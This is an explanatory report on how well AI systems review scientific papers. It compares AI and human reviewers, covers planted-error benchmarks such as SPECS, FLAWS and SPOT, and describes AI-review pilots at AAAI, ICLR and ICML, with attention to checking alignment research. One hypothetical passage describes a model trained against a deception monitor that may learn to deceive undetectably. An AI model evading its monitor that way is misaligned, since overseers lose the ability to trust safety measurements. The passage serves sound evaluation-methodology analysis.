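The AI reviewers also missed many of the criticisms that human reviewers made. A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, roughly the same share as a second human reviewer (about 26%). Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the same parts of the paper as the human reviewers 83% of the time, but made the same criticism only 46% of the time. Even among the human criticisms that experts rated fully positive, the three together missed about 41%. For a laboratory that wants to know whether a safety result has a serious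 flaw, this 41% miss rate matters more than the 60% composite score.

The AI reviewers repeated one another much more than the human reviewers did. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the two made the same point. GPT-5.4 found a match in 21% of AI–AI pairs and about 3% of human–human pairs, so a second AI reviewer adds fewer new points than a second person does.

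However, part of the sevenfold gap comes from list length. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and share two, they match on 2 of 16 possible pairs (12.5%). If they make nine each and still share two, they match on 2 of 81 (2.5%). The AI reviewers made about four criticisms per paper and the human reviewers about nine, so some of the gap would appear even if pairs of AI reviewers shared as many points as pairs of human reviewers.

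Experts' written comments give some idea of why the AI reviewers go wrong. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of these comments into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common were:

- ignoring what is normal in the field, as with the CERN paper (54 comments)
- being too harsh or asking for work beyond the paper's scope (46)
- claiming that something is missing when the paper contains it, as with the air pollution study (37)
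- repeating what the other AI reviewers wrote (28)
- being vague or long-winded without recommending anything (24)

The main strengths were checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and reading the source code (28).

Some of this should carry over to alignment research, where many results depend on code that a busy human reviewer may not open. An automated reviewer that ignores the field's norms may even do less harm there, because alignment is a young field and an evaluation method's popularity is weak evidence that it measures what people think it does. It is a more serious problem when the reviewer overlooks something the paper states, because people then have to spend time checking false alarms.

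### Using AI to rate the reviews

Expert ratings are too slow to repeat for every new model, so Kim and colleagues also built PeerReview Bench, a set of 78 papers on which an AI judge answers the same three questions. They justify using an AI judge by showing that AI judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 87.9% of the time. But a judge that marked every criticism correct would agree with them about as often, because the experts marked about 88% of the criticisms correct.

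The AI judge also seems to be much more generous than the experts. This table compares the share of fully positive criticisms in the expert study with the share on the benchmark:

| | Experts | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50% | 53% |

The two columns come from different sets of reviews, but the models and instructions were the same, so GPT-5.2 is unlikely to have really improved by 29 percentage points. Kim and colleagues list leniency towards technically detailed criticisms among the AI judge's faults. The same caution applies to the 95.5% reported in CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study* for the team's own public reviewing tool, because that figure also comes from the benchmark.

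The benchmark also measures what share of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms an AI reviewer makes. With a limit of five criticisms, the best model found 39%. Raising the limit to fifteen increased GPT-5.4's score from 27% to 42%, so the limit explains some of what the AI reviewers missed. Newer models didn't reliably do better. On the combined score, Claude Opus 4.7 was level with Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below the versions they replaced.

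### A stronger claim from Harvard

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, go much further than Kim and colleagues. Their institute at Harvard runs rapidPeer, which pays academics to review draft papers before journal submission. They used 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers submitted between 2019 and 2026. The reviews seem to have been good, since 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with specially written instructions and web search.

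GPT-5.5, acting as judge, preferred the AI review in every pair, according to Times Higher Education. Three former journal editors also ranked ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. If each editor ranked all ten, that makes 30 judgements, 26 of them for the AI. If those judgements were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. But they involve only ten pairs of reviews and three editors, so the uncertainty is larger. The editors strongly preferred the AI reviews, but the sample is a small basis for the word "dominate".

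Language models may prefer text written by other language models, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test for this. They also checked the reviews' claims against the papers, and found no invented sources in the AI reviews and about a third as many incorrect claims as in the human ones. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had found more mistakes in the AI reviews than in the best human reviews. The newer model may account for some of the difference. The checks also differed, and comparing a claim with the paper will catch a misreading but may miss a mistaken belief about the field that a specialist would notice.

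In a newsletter, the academic Musgrave calls the paper interesting but says it claims too much. Musgrave had a newer Claude model review it, and the model was critical too. The most serious objection is that the judges didn't see the papers under review, and King and Worthington do describe GPT-5.5's overall ranking as based on the reviews alone. A judge who sees only the reviews can tell whether a criticism sounds specific and helpful, but not whether the reviewer missed a worse problem. Musgrave also objects that the judges used a fixed list of criteria, whereas a good human reviewer concentrates on the few points that matter most. A further complaint, that nobody tested whether the judge simply preferred AI prose, seems mistaken given the rewriting test.

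Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also considers the method flawed. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the study as a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help authors improve their papers. Even that conclusion is partly an inference, because King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved.

King and Worthington mention two other comparisons from 2026, one favoring human reviewers and the other favoring AI. In the first, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open. In the second, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which came from AI, and they scored those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results can be right, since the first study measured what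 the reviews covered and the second measured how good they seemed to editors. Kim and colleagues found something similar within one study, where the best human reviewers made a larger number of useful criticisms but a higher proportion of the AI reviewers' criticisms were useful.

### Uneven strengths on machine-learning papers

*PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 600 papers from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025 with reviews by five automated systems from 2024 and 2025. It scores reviews from 0 to 1 on four main qualities. Depth is how much of a review consists of specific reasons rather than bare assertions. Novelty is how well earlier literature supports the reviewer's statements about what is new. The third score is the share of known critical flaws that the reviewer mentions. Constructiveness is how specific, well argued and usable the comments are.

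| | Depth | Novelty | Critical flaws found | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| DeepReview | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| SEA-E | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| TreeReview | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Each column has a different top scorer, and no automated system does well in all of them. Reviewer2 found twice the share of critical flaws that human reviewers did, but its reviews gave fewer reasons. SEA-E ranked first on novelty but last on critical flaws.

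Loc and colleagues had no independent list of flaws against which to score Reviewer2, so its result is less encouraging for safety research than it would otherwise be. They pooled the flaws that human and AI reviewers had mentioned, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, decided which were valid and which were critical. A flaw that everyone missed therefore lowers no reviewer's score, and a system that lists many flaws adds to the pool used to score it. Fifteen experienced researchers checked the model's judgements on 25 papers. They agreed with it 78% of the time on whether a flaw was valid, but agreement on severity was only fair after correcting for chance.

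SEA-E's lead on novelty could be explained by how often it agrees with authors that their work is new. It did so in 83% of its comments on novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers. Praise passes PRISM's check more easily than criticism does, because a reviewer who denies that an idea is new needs an earlier paper that contains it.

### A good review and a correct verdict

Loc and colleagues also compared how each reviewer scored on accepted and rejected papers. Human reviewers scored about five percentage points higher on critical flaws when the conference had rejected the paper. The automated systems' scores were nearly the same for both groups. Loc and colleagues take this as their strongest evidence that the systems lack human judgement.

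That conclusion goes too far because, as with ReviewerToo, the human reviews helped cause the rejections. Also, a reviewer that finds the same share of the flaws in good papers as in bad ones is working as it should. But the result shows that an automated review can score well for quality while giving little indication of whether the paper deserves acceptance.

The difference matters most when a single flaw is enough to reject a conclusion. Suppose an automated alignment researcher reports that a new model is honest, and two reviewers read the report. The first makes four criticisms, about the sample size, a missing comparison, the statistics and an unclear definition. All four are correct, significant and well supported, so the review is 100% fully positive. The second makes nine trivial comments and then points out that the model had recognised it was being tested. That review is only 10%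 fully positive, even though it found the flaw that justifies rejecting the conclusion.

Ratings of individual criticisms can show whether a review is worth reading, but not whether it found the decisive flaw, because raters judge only the criticisms the reviewer made, not flaws that everyone overlooked. This is even harder to judge from the study by Kim and colleagues, because all 82 papers were eventually published in *Nature* or a sister journal and probably few had a flaw that should have prevented publication. rapidPeer's reviewers are instructed to help the author revise, and not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. A laboratory could reasonably cite these results to justify giving its alignment researchers, human or AI, automated comments on their drafts, but they are much weaker grounds for letting an automated reviewer approve a safety result.

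None of these studies reports separate results for alignment papers. Kim and colleagues included no AI papers, and PRISM groups its results by conference and decision, not by topic. Alignment reviews might also be harder to rate, since many of the field's questions are poorly defined. Even in the established sciences that Kim and colleagues studied, two experts gave a criticism the same significance rating only 60% of the time.

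## Tests with errors known in advance

One way to measure what a reviewer misses is to plant errors in sound papers and see whether the reviewer finds them, as Nihar Shah has proposed. Testers can also use papers whose authors have admitted a mistake. In either case, the reviewer's detection rate is the share of known errors it names.

A detection rate means little without a count of false alarms. A reviewer that objected to every paragraph would catch nearly every error, but someone would have to check every objection. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that raises ten issues each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance that one of them is the critical error. Over ten readings, the model would raise about 100 issues and identify the critical error once on average. If the readings are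 independent, there is still a 35% chance that all ten miss it (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Researchers can count false alarms by having the same reviewer read the unaltered paper, but some of its objections may be right. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 91 real errors in 83 papers, each confirmed by the paper's authors or a retraction notice. It warns that these papers may contain other, unrecorded errors, and recommends that experts check whatever a model flags. This checking takes time, which may be why detection rates are so much easier to find than false alarm rates.

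### How many planted errors people find

Human reviewers do badly on these tests. Between 2022 and 2024, Shah worked with the program chairs of a leading machine-learning conference to put altered papers through its normal review process. According to slides from the NeurIPS session on AI in peer review, the team wrote one paper and three variants, each with one major error in a key contribution. The errors were all in the main text, and the experiment produced 79 reviews.

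*Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025) reports the results Shah gave at a seminar. Of the reviewers, 54 did not comment on the part with the error, 19 thought it was sound, and one wrote that it looked fishy. Makkuni gives these numbers for the most blatant of the three errors. They add up to 74, but the slides give 79 as the total for the experiment. The exact detection rate is therefore unclear, but even if the five missing reviewers all questioned the error, that would be only 6 of 79 (under 8%).

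GPT-4 reviewed the same variants. It found one error every time, found another only sometimes, after Shah directed it to the right part of the paper, and never found the third. If Makkuni is right about which error the counts refer to, a 2023 language model reliably caught a mistake that almost every human reviewer let through. As Shah notes in the slides, three errors in one paper are too few for a general comparison.

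Human reviewers scored higher in a much larger experiment at the medical journal BMJ. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the experimenters put nine major errors into each of three accepted articles and sent them to more than 600 reviewers. On average, reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine errors, or about 30%. Some may have stopped listing errors once they had found enough to reject the article, so 30% could understate what they noticed. Still, an automated reviewer doesn't need a very high detection rate to match people on this kind of task.

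### SPECS

Biswas and colleagues built a test called SPECS to evaluate the review system that AAAI used for its 2026 conference. They had a language model edit the source files of papers accepted at the previous year's conference, planting one error at a time. Each error concerned how the paper defines its problem ("story"), how clearly it is written, whether its experiments are sufficient, whether its technical content is correct, or how it relates to earlier work ("significance"). A language model then judged whether each review explicitly named the planted error.

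They compared the full system, which examines the five areas in separate stages and then combines the findings, with a single prompt asking for a review:

| Kind of error | Planted errors | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
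| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system did better on every kind of error, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. It was weakest on errors about significance, perhaps because a reviewer needs to know the earlier literature to see that a paper misrepresents it.

Some of that weakness came from the way the system put its reviews together. The stage dedicated to significance found 82 of the 154 errors, but the final reviews included only 69, so at least 13 were lost between that stage's notes and the final reviews. A laboratory that uses such a system on safety research should keep the notes from each stage, because a short, readable review may leave out an important objection.

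The SPECS figures are detection rates only, and the comparison is with a simpler prompt, not with human reviewers. A language model planted the errors and a language model judged the detections, so the planted "errors" might not be real errors, or the judge might give credit for a vague remark.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure and had people check both steps. For each of 59 papers, people checked one error planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and one planted by GPT-5. They judged 53 of Gemini's errors and 57 of GPT-5's to be valid. In 253 cases where two people agreed on whether a model had found the error, they counted 63 detections and the automated judge counted 68, a difference too small to change the overall result. Judging is probably harder in SPECS, where the judge has to interpret a full review instead of a list of quoted passages.

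### FLAWS and errors that models find hard

FLAWS contains 713 altered papers from ICML 2025. For each paper, a model listed the main claims and then changed the text so that one claim no longer held. The models under test were told to look for errors and could return up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance. A model got credit if one of its passages matched the altered text or another passage that the error affected.

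| | Error in first passage | In first three | In first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

These scores are much lower than the SPECS scores, largely because Xi and colleagues designed a difficult test. They threw out errors that the model planting them considered too easy. They then told a fresh copy of that model that the paper contained an error and threw out every error it found. At this last step, GPT-5 found 726 of its own 1,358 remaining errors. The 39.1% is therefore GPT-5's score on errors that GPT-5 or Gemini had already failed to find, and it is a poor guide to how often GPT-5 would catch a typical mistake.

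GPT-5 returned about 8.5 passages per paper, so a person checking 100 papers would read about 850 passages and come across 39 of the planted errors, or one for about every 22 passages. Some of the other passages may point to real problems too. Reading only each paper's top-ranked passage would take far less time but catch just nine errors.

One of the altered papers concerns reviewers who collude to review each other's submissions. Conferences often match papers to reviewers by similarity to the reviewer's own work, and give extra weight to papers the reviewer asks for. In the original, such a request doubled the match score. Gemini changed this to a fixed bonus of 0.1. For a typical similarity of 0.52, a request originally raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52, but in the altered paper it raises the score only to 0.36. Requests now have much less influence, so the formula no longer supports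 the paper's claim that colluders could get up to 30% of the papers they were after.

The new formula looks fine by itself, so a reviewer has to work out its effect and compare that with a result reported pages later. Gemini missed the error when tested. Grok 4 got credit because the sixth of the seven passages it quoted contained the formula. But quoting the right passage is easier than explaining what is wrong with it, so even FLAWS may overstate how well the models understood the errors.

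### Mismatches between results and claims

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested a narrower skill, which is noticing that a paper's conclusions don't follow from its results. They made 931 altered copies of 133 conference papers. In 391 copies, a model had broken the paper's logic in one of three ways:

- overstating a main finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause
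- adding a conclusion that no experiment supported
- weakening a result while leaving the conclusion unchanged

The other 540 copies had harmless changes, such as British instead of American spelling. Reviews of these copies show how much a review changes when nothing important in the paper has changed. If a reviewer detects faulty logic, its reviews of the flawed copies should change more, with more comments on soundness, fewer positive statements and lower scores.

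None of the twelve automated reviewers passed. On all three measures, the flawed copies had no significantly larger effect than the harmless ones. To check that the test could detect a good reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial one that already knew about each flaw, added a comment on it and lowered the score. The test easily detected that reviewer.

This result is less absolute than the paper's title suggests. The reviewers ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Some of the edits were very small, such as one that inserted the word "significant". The people who checked the edits judged that about 90% of them made the paper unsound overall, but they often disagreed about particular edits. The test also measures average changes in reviews, so it could miss a reviewer that occasionally named a flaw.

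*ProReviewer* (2026) counted such mentions directly, on 115 of the flawed papers. The paper's own system did best, identifying 27% of the errors. The AI Scientist's reviewer, running on the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, identified 21%. That reviewer caught about a quarter of the errors in results and conclusions but only 9% of the overstated findings. The specialised reviewing systems DeepReview and CycleReviewer identified 5% and 2%. Automated reviewers can therefore detect some faulty logic, but these missed most of it.

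### Change over time

The earliest of these tests had very small samples. Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers with one error each, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors. It did better when they asked it to look for errors than when they asked for a review. The instructions given to an automated reviewer can therefore affect how many errors it finds, as they affected its strictness in the tests against conference decisions.

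SPOT uses real errors in full-length papers. The best score on it in 2025 was 21.1%. In 2026, Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) on the 29 SPOT errors that involve equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. PAT found 26 (89.7%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model PAT runs on, found 16 (55.2%) with a single request.

PAT divides a paper into sections and spends more computing power on the difficult ones. Separate agents check each section with the whole paper available as context, and another agent combines their reports and uses Google Search to look for invented references. This approach helped with a pure mathematics paper on dual Banach spaces. The review from the single request accepted a false claim central to the argument, but PAT constructed a counterexample showing that the main theorem didn't hold.

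The rise from 21% to 90% exaggerates the progress. The 2025 grader required an exact match with the recorded error, while Jayaram and colleagues accepted logically equivalent descriptions and had a person check each grade. The 21.1% score also doesn't correspond to a whole number of errors out of 29, so it probably comes from the full benchmark, which contains many duplicated images and other problems with figures. The comparison between PAT and the single request is fairer because both used the same papers and grader.

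With only 29 errors, PAT's true rate on similar papers could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%. Retraction notices are also public, so some of the answers may have been in Gemini's training data or turned up in PAT's searches.

The 89.7% doesn't account for false alarms either, but a survey of authors who tried PAT in conference pilots gives some idea of them. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 56% of 124 respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. At ICML, 65% of 733 did. One of the most common complaints was that PAT had called a correct proof wrong. The pilots used an older model than the one in the SPOT test, so the current tool may be more accurate.

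Recent results on planted errors also suggest progress, at least for the best systems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers, ranging from subtle to blatant. The strongest systems, including ones based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, found 57–73% of the subtle errors. Two freely downloadable systems trained to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of all the errors planted in those papers. A laboratory therefore can't assume that an AI reviewer will detect errors nearly as well as the best one does.

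### Which errors matter in an alignment paper

Automated reviewers seem best at finding errors in calculations and proofs. PAT found 90% of real errors of this kind, and correctness was the AAAI system's best category in SPECS. A reviewer can often check a calculation or proof by redoing a step or finding a counterexample. Scores are lower for detecting overstated claims, which requires judging how much the evidence supports. The tests used different models and errors of different difficulty, so this ranking is approximate.

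Automated review is hardest to assess on weak evaluation design. The AAAI system found 75% of the planted problems with experiments, nearly as high a share as for correctness errors. But AI conference papers follow familiar patterns, and a system trained on thousands of them may detect that a standard comparison is missing. Alignment researchers often have to invent their own measures, so there may be no standard to compare them with.

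Suppose a laboratory wants to stop its model from deceiving users. A second model, the monitor, reads the conversations and flags deception, and the laboratory trains the first model to avoid flags. The monitor flags 400 of 5,000 conversations before training and 25 afterwards. The laboratory's paper reports that deception fell from 8% to 0.5%.

The arithmetic is right and the sample is large, but the model could have avoided flags either by becoming honest or by learning to deceive in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Either change would produce the same 25 flags. The evaluation counts flags, so it doesn't directly measure how often the model deceives, which is what the conclusion is about. To tell which change occurred, the laboratory would need a held-out test, one it never used while developing the method. For example, people could investigate a random sample of conversations that the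 monitor had passed.

A good automated reviewer would probably notice if the paper had printed 0.05% instead of 0.5%, but correcting that number would not fix the wrong conclusion. The mismatch between the measure and the claim matters far more for a safety decision, and it is more like the errors that automated reviewers missed in Dycke and Gurevych's test.

Testers could also plant this flaw by taking a study that used a separate test and rewriting it so that the same monitor served for both training and evaluation. *Tampered ML* (2026) does something similar with ordinary machine-learning experiments, and checks that each planted flaw is real. People see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one. After choosing, they learn what the flaw is and judge whether it matters. A set of alignment evaluations built this way would be much better evidence of how reliable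 a safety reviewer is than any score on general conference papers.

### Errors that nobody knows how to plant

Even a test built from alignment papers would contain only errors that a person or a model had thought of. SPOT partly avoids this by using real mistakes from papers, but somebody had to notice those mistakes first, so it too leaves out errors that no human recognises.

A high detection rate on the test can therefore be misleading about the errors that remain. Suppose 100 studies are wrong, 80 because of familiar errors and 20 because of errors unlike anything in the test. A reviewer that detects 75% of the first group and 10% of the second will miss 20 studies with familiar errors and 18 with unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar errors would then account for a fifth of the flawed studies but almost half of those missed. The detection rate on the test would be 75%, but the rate across all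 100 studies would be 62%.

Dycke and Gurevych argue that a reviewer that fails on the simple, controlled flaws in their test will also fail on real papers, but that one that passes may still do badly on real papers. The test can therefore provide good reason not to rely on a reviewer, but it can't justify relying on one by itself.

Testers can also look for errors that nobody planted. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used language models to search published AI papers for mistakes. Experts who check the results of such a search can learn how many of the reported errors are real, and they may discover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. But they can't tell how many errors the search missed.

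## Automated reviewing in use at conferences

Tests with planted errors measure what an automated reviewer can find, but not what people do with its reviews. The main evidence on that comes from AAAI's 2026 conference, which reviewed papers between August and November 2025. Authors submitted more than 30,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, and the organisers recruited a committee of over 28,000 people. Biswas and colleagues gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones.

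### How AAAI produced its AI reviews

The system ran on GPT-5 and handled each paper in six steps:

1. A separate program converted the PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables, because the model had misread these in early trials. The model received both versions.
2. The model examined the five areas that SPECS tests, from story to significance, in separate stages. Each stage could use the results of the earlier ones.
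3. It combined the findings into a draft review.
4. It reread the draft against the paper and listed unsupported claims, factual mistakes and unclear citations.
5. It revised the draft to fix these problems.
6. A second model, o4-mini, searched the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, missing parts and anything that revealed the authors' names. People then inspected the reviews it flagged.

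The run took less than 24 hours and cost less than $1 per paper, or at most about $23,000 in total, which OpenAI donated as credits. The team ran 30% of the papers through the five stages first and inspected the output before continuing. But nobody could have checked the content of 22,977 reviews in a day, and o4-mini wasn't given the papers, so it couldn't detect mistaken criticisms. For most papers, the only check on whether the criticisms were right was the reviewing model's own rereading in step 4.

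Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations from 100 randomly chosen reviews and found no invented references, though one citation gave the wrong venue.

When searching for related work, the system's model was instructed to use only published papers and disregard preprints. This would work badly for alignment research, much of which appears first, or only, as preprints, laboratory reports and forum posts. A reviewer that ignored these would often miss the closest earlier work, including known objections to the method under review.

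The AI reviews could affect decisions even though they gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. AAAI reviews papers in two phases. In the first, the senior committee members deciding which papers would continue could read the AI review alongside at least two human ones. Authors could reply to the reviews only if their paper reached the second phase, so a mistaken AI criticism could count against a paper in the first phase before its authors could correct it.

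### What participants thought of the AI reviews

The organisers attached a questionnaire to every review, human or AI, and received 5,834 responses from authors and committee members. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. On average, they preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. Biswas and colleagues give the size of the difference for eight of them:

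| Criterion | Difference in average rating (positive means AI did better) |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
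| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

These averages combine ratings from authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors supplied 575 of the 2,009 responses about AI reviews (29%), but 2,500 of the 3,825 about human reviews (65%). Authors may be harsher judges, since the reviews criticise their own work. If authors rated every review 0 for thoroughness and committee members rated every review 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, even though each group rated both kinds of review equally.

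This can't explain the whole preference, because authors considered separately also preferred the AI reviews, by a wider margin than committee members did. Disappointed authors weren't the only ones who favored the AI reviews, since authors whose papers were accepted also rated them as more thorough. But the true gaps could be quite different from those in the table.

Answering was also voluntary, and people with strong feelings were probably the most likely to answer. Even if every response about an AI review concerned a different paper, respondents rated fewer than 9% of the AI reviews.

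Everyone knew which review came from the AI, and this could have biased the ratings in either direction. Many of those who wrote comments objected in principle to AI in peer review. Others may have given the AI credit for exceeding low expectations, since 55.6% said its reviews showed capabilities beyond what they had expected.

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not, while 61.5% expected such reviews to be useful in future. People can find AI reviews useful without wanting conferences to adopt them officially. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

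Committee members' answers are more informative for safety work, because many of them had reviewed papers themselves and could say what a human would have noticed. Among them, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching. But 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. The most common criticism in the written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

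Only 13.8% of committee respondents said that the AI review changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it didn't. The true share could be higher, because people don't always notice what has influenced them. Even a few changed evaluations could be valuable if the AI review pointed out a fatal flaw, or harmful if it raised a false alarm. The survey doesn't show which was more common.

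AAAI's decisions also can't show whether AI reviews made the committee's decisions more correct. Every paper received an AI review, so no comparison group shows what the committee would have decided without one. Even a comparison group would show only whether decisions changed, not whether they improved. To measure improvement, a conference could include papers with known errors, as Shah and the program chairs did in their experiment with human reviewers. It could then give AI reviews to only some committees and compare how many of the flawed papers each group accepted.

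### AI help for reviewers and authors

ICLR had already run a randomised experiment in 2025, but with a less ambitious kind of AI help. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a system that commented on the reviewers' work and left the judgement of the submission to them. The system checked each comment in randomly selected reviews for vague criticism, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional language. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, the system posted suggestions, which the reviewer knew came from AI and could ignore.

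More than 20,000 reviews received this feedback, and 27% of the reviewers who received it revised their reviews. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that the revised reviews became 80 words longer and that people judged them more informative. In a blind comparison, judges preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

The 89% applies only to reviewers who chose to revise, and they would tend to accept suggestions they considered good. The other 73% left their reviews as they were. Reviews grew by about 22 words on average across everyone who received feedback. The effect on the later discussion is better evidence because it comes from comparing whole randomised groups. Reviewers selected for feedback wrote longer and more substantive replies to authors, whether or not they had revised.

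This kind of help can improve the criticisms a reviewer makes, but it can do little to supply missing ones. The ICLR system checked only the comments a review contained, so it would not have detected that many reviews in Shah's experiment missed the planted error.

The next experiment gives reviewers more freedom. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS built a language-model interface into its reviewing website. It randomly assigns each paper that a participating reviewer handles to one of three conditions:

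- the reviewer works without AI
- the reviewer can use the model with minimal guidance
- the reviewer can use the model with more structured guidance

The area chair then rates the review without knowing which condition it came from. This avoids the labelling problem in the AAAI survey. Comparing the two AI conditions could also show whether it matters how people use the model. Reviewers and authors both have to consent, so participants may be more open to AI than the average reviewer. The area chairs' ratings, like the expert ratings of reviews, are also unlikely to reveal a flaw that every reviewer missed. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published results yet.

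ICML 2026 offered authors private AI feedback before the submission deadline. They could send a paper to Google's Paper Assistant Tool and usually receive comments within about half an hour. The tool handled about 4,500 papers in 13 days. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports a survey with 869 responses, in which 92.1% said they would use the tool again.

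Two other survey results concern what authors did in response to the feedback. Among respondents whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said the feedback had led them to run new experiments. People seldom spend hours on a criticism they consider worthless, so these answers are better evidence of value than a satisfaction rating. But the respondents were self-selected, and the tool's developers and the conference's organisers wrote the report. Some of the new experiments may also have been unnecessary.

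An alignment laboratory could copy this arrangement at little risk, as long as authors had to check each criticism and someone else still reviewed the final result. If the laboratory later used the same tool to decide whether to accept the work, the authors would already have had a chance to learn what it flags.

### Reviewers who use AI on their own

Many reviewers use AI that their conference didn't provide. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that a detector made by the company Pangram classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 (21%) as AI-generated. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* cites an earlier estimate that at least 15.8% of ICLR reviews were AI-assisted. "Assisted" is a broader category than "generated", so the two figures can't show how fast the practice is growing.

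The detector's false positives probably account for little of the 21%. NeurIPS reports in a post about AI-written position papers that audits found a false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag fewer than 80 of 75,800 human reviews, though it may do worse on short, formulaic text such as reviews. The detector can't determine from the wording whether the reviewer read the paper and formed an opinion before asking a model to write it up.

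An AI-generated review didn't necessarily break a conference's rules. In 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Other conferences were stricter. NeurIPS, for example, told its 2026 reviewers not to share submissions with any "unsanctioned" language model.

Scores in the AI-generated ICLR reviews were less closely related to the final decisions than scores in the human reviews. On 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the average score in AI-generated reviews. Each paper had about four reviews and only a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so the human average usually combined more scores. This made it less noisy, which explains part of the gap. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews that looked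 machine-written. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the AI-generated reviews were worse.

Biswas and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Russo Latona and colleagues that links AI-assisted reviews to higher scores and acceptance rates. This suggests that unofficial AI use already affects which papers conferences accept. The additional papers may have deserved acceptance, but more lenient reviewing would be bad for safety research.

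In 2026, ICML tried to accommodate people on both sides of the debate over using language models in peer review. Under Policy A of ICML's *LLM Policy*, reviewers may not use language models at any stage, except inadvertently in tools such as spelling checkers. Policy B lets them use a model to understand the paper and polish their wording, but they have to assess the paper themselves. Reviewers could choose a policy, and the organisers assigned one to those without a preference. The organisers used surveys to help design the policies, but the surveys provided weak evidence. The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* points out that only 74 of the 500 reviewers who received the last survey answered it.

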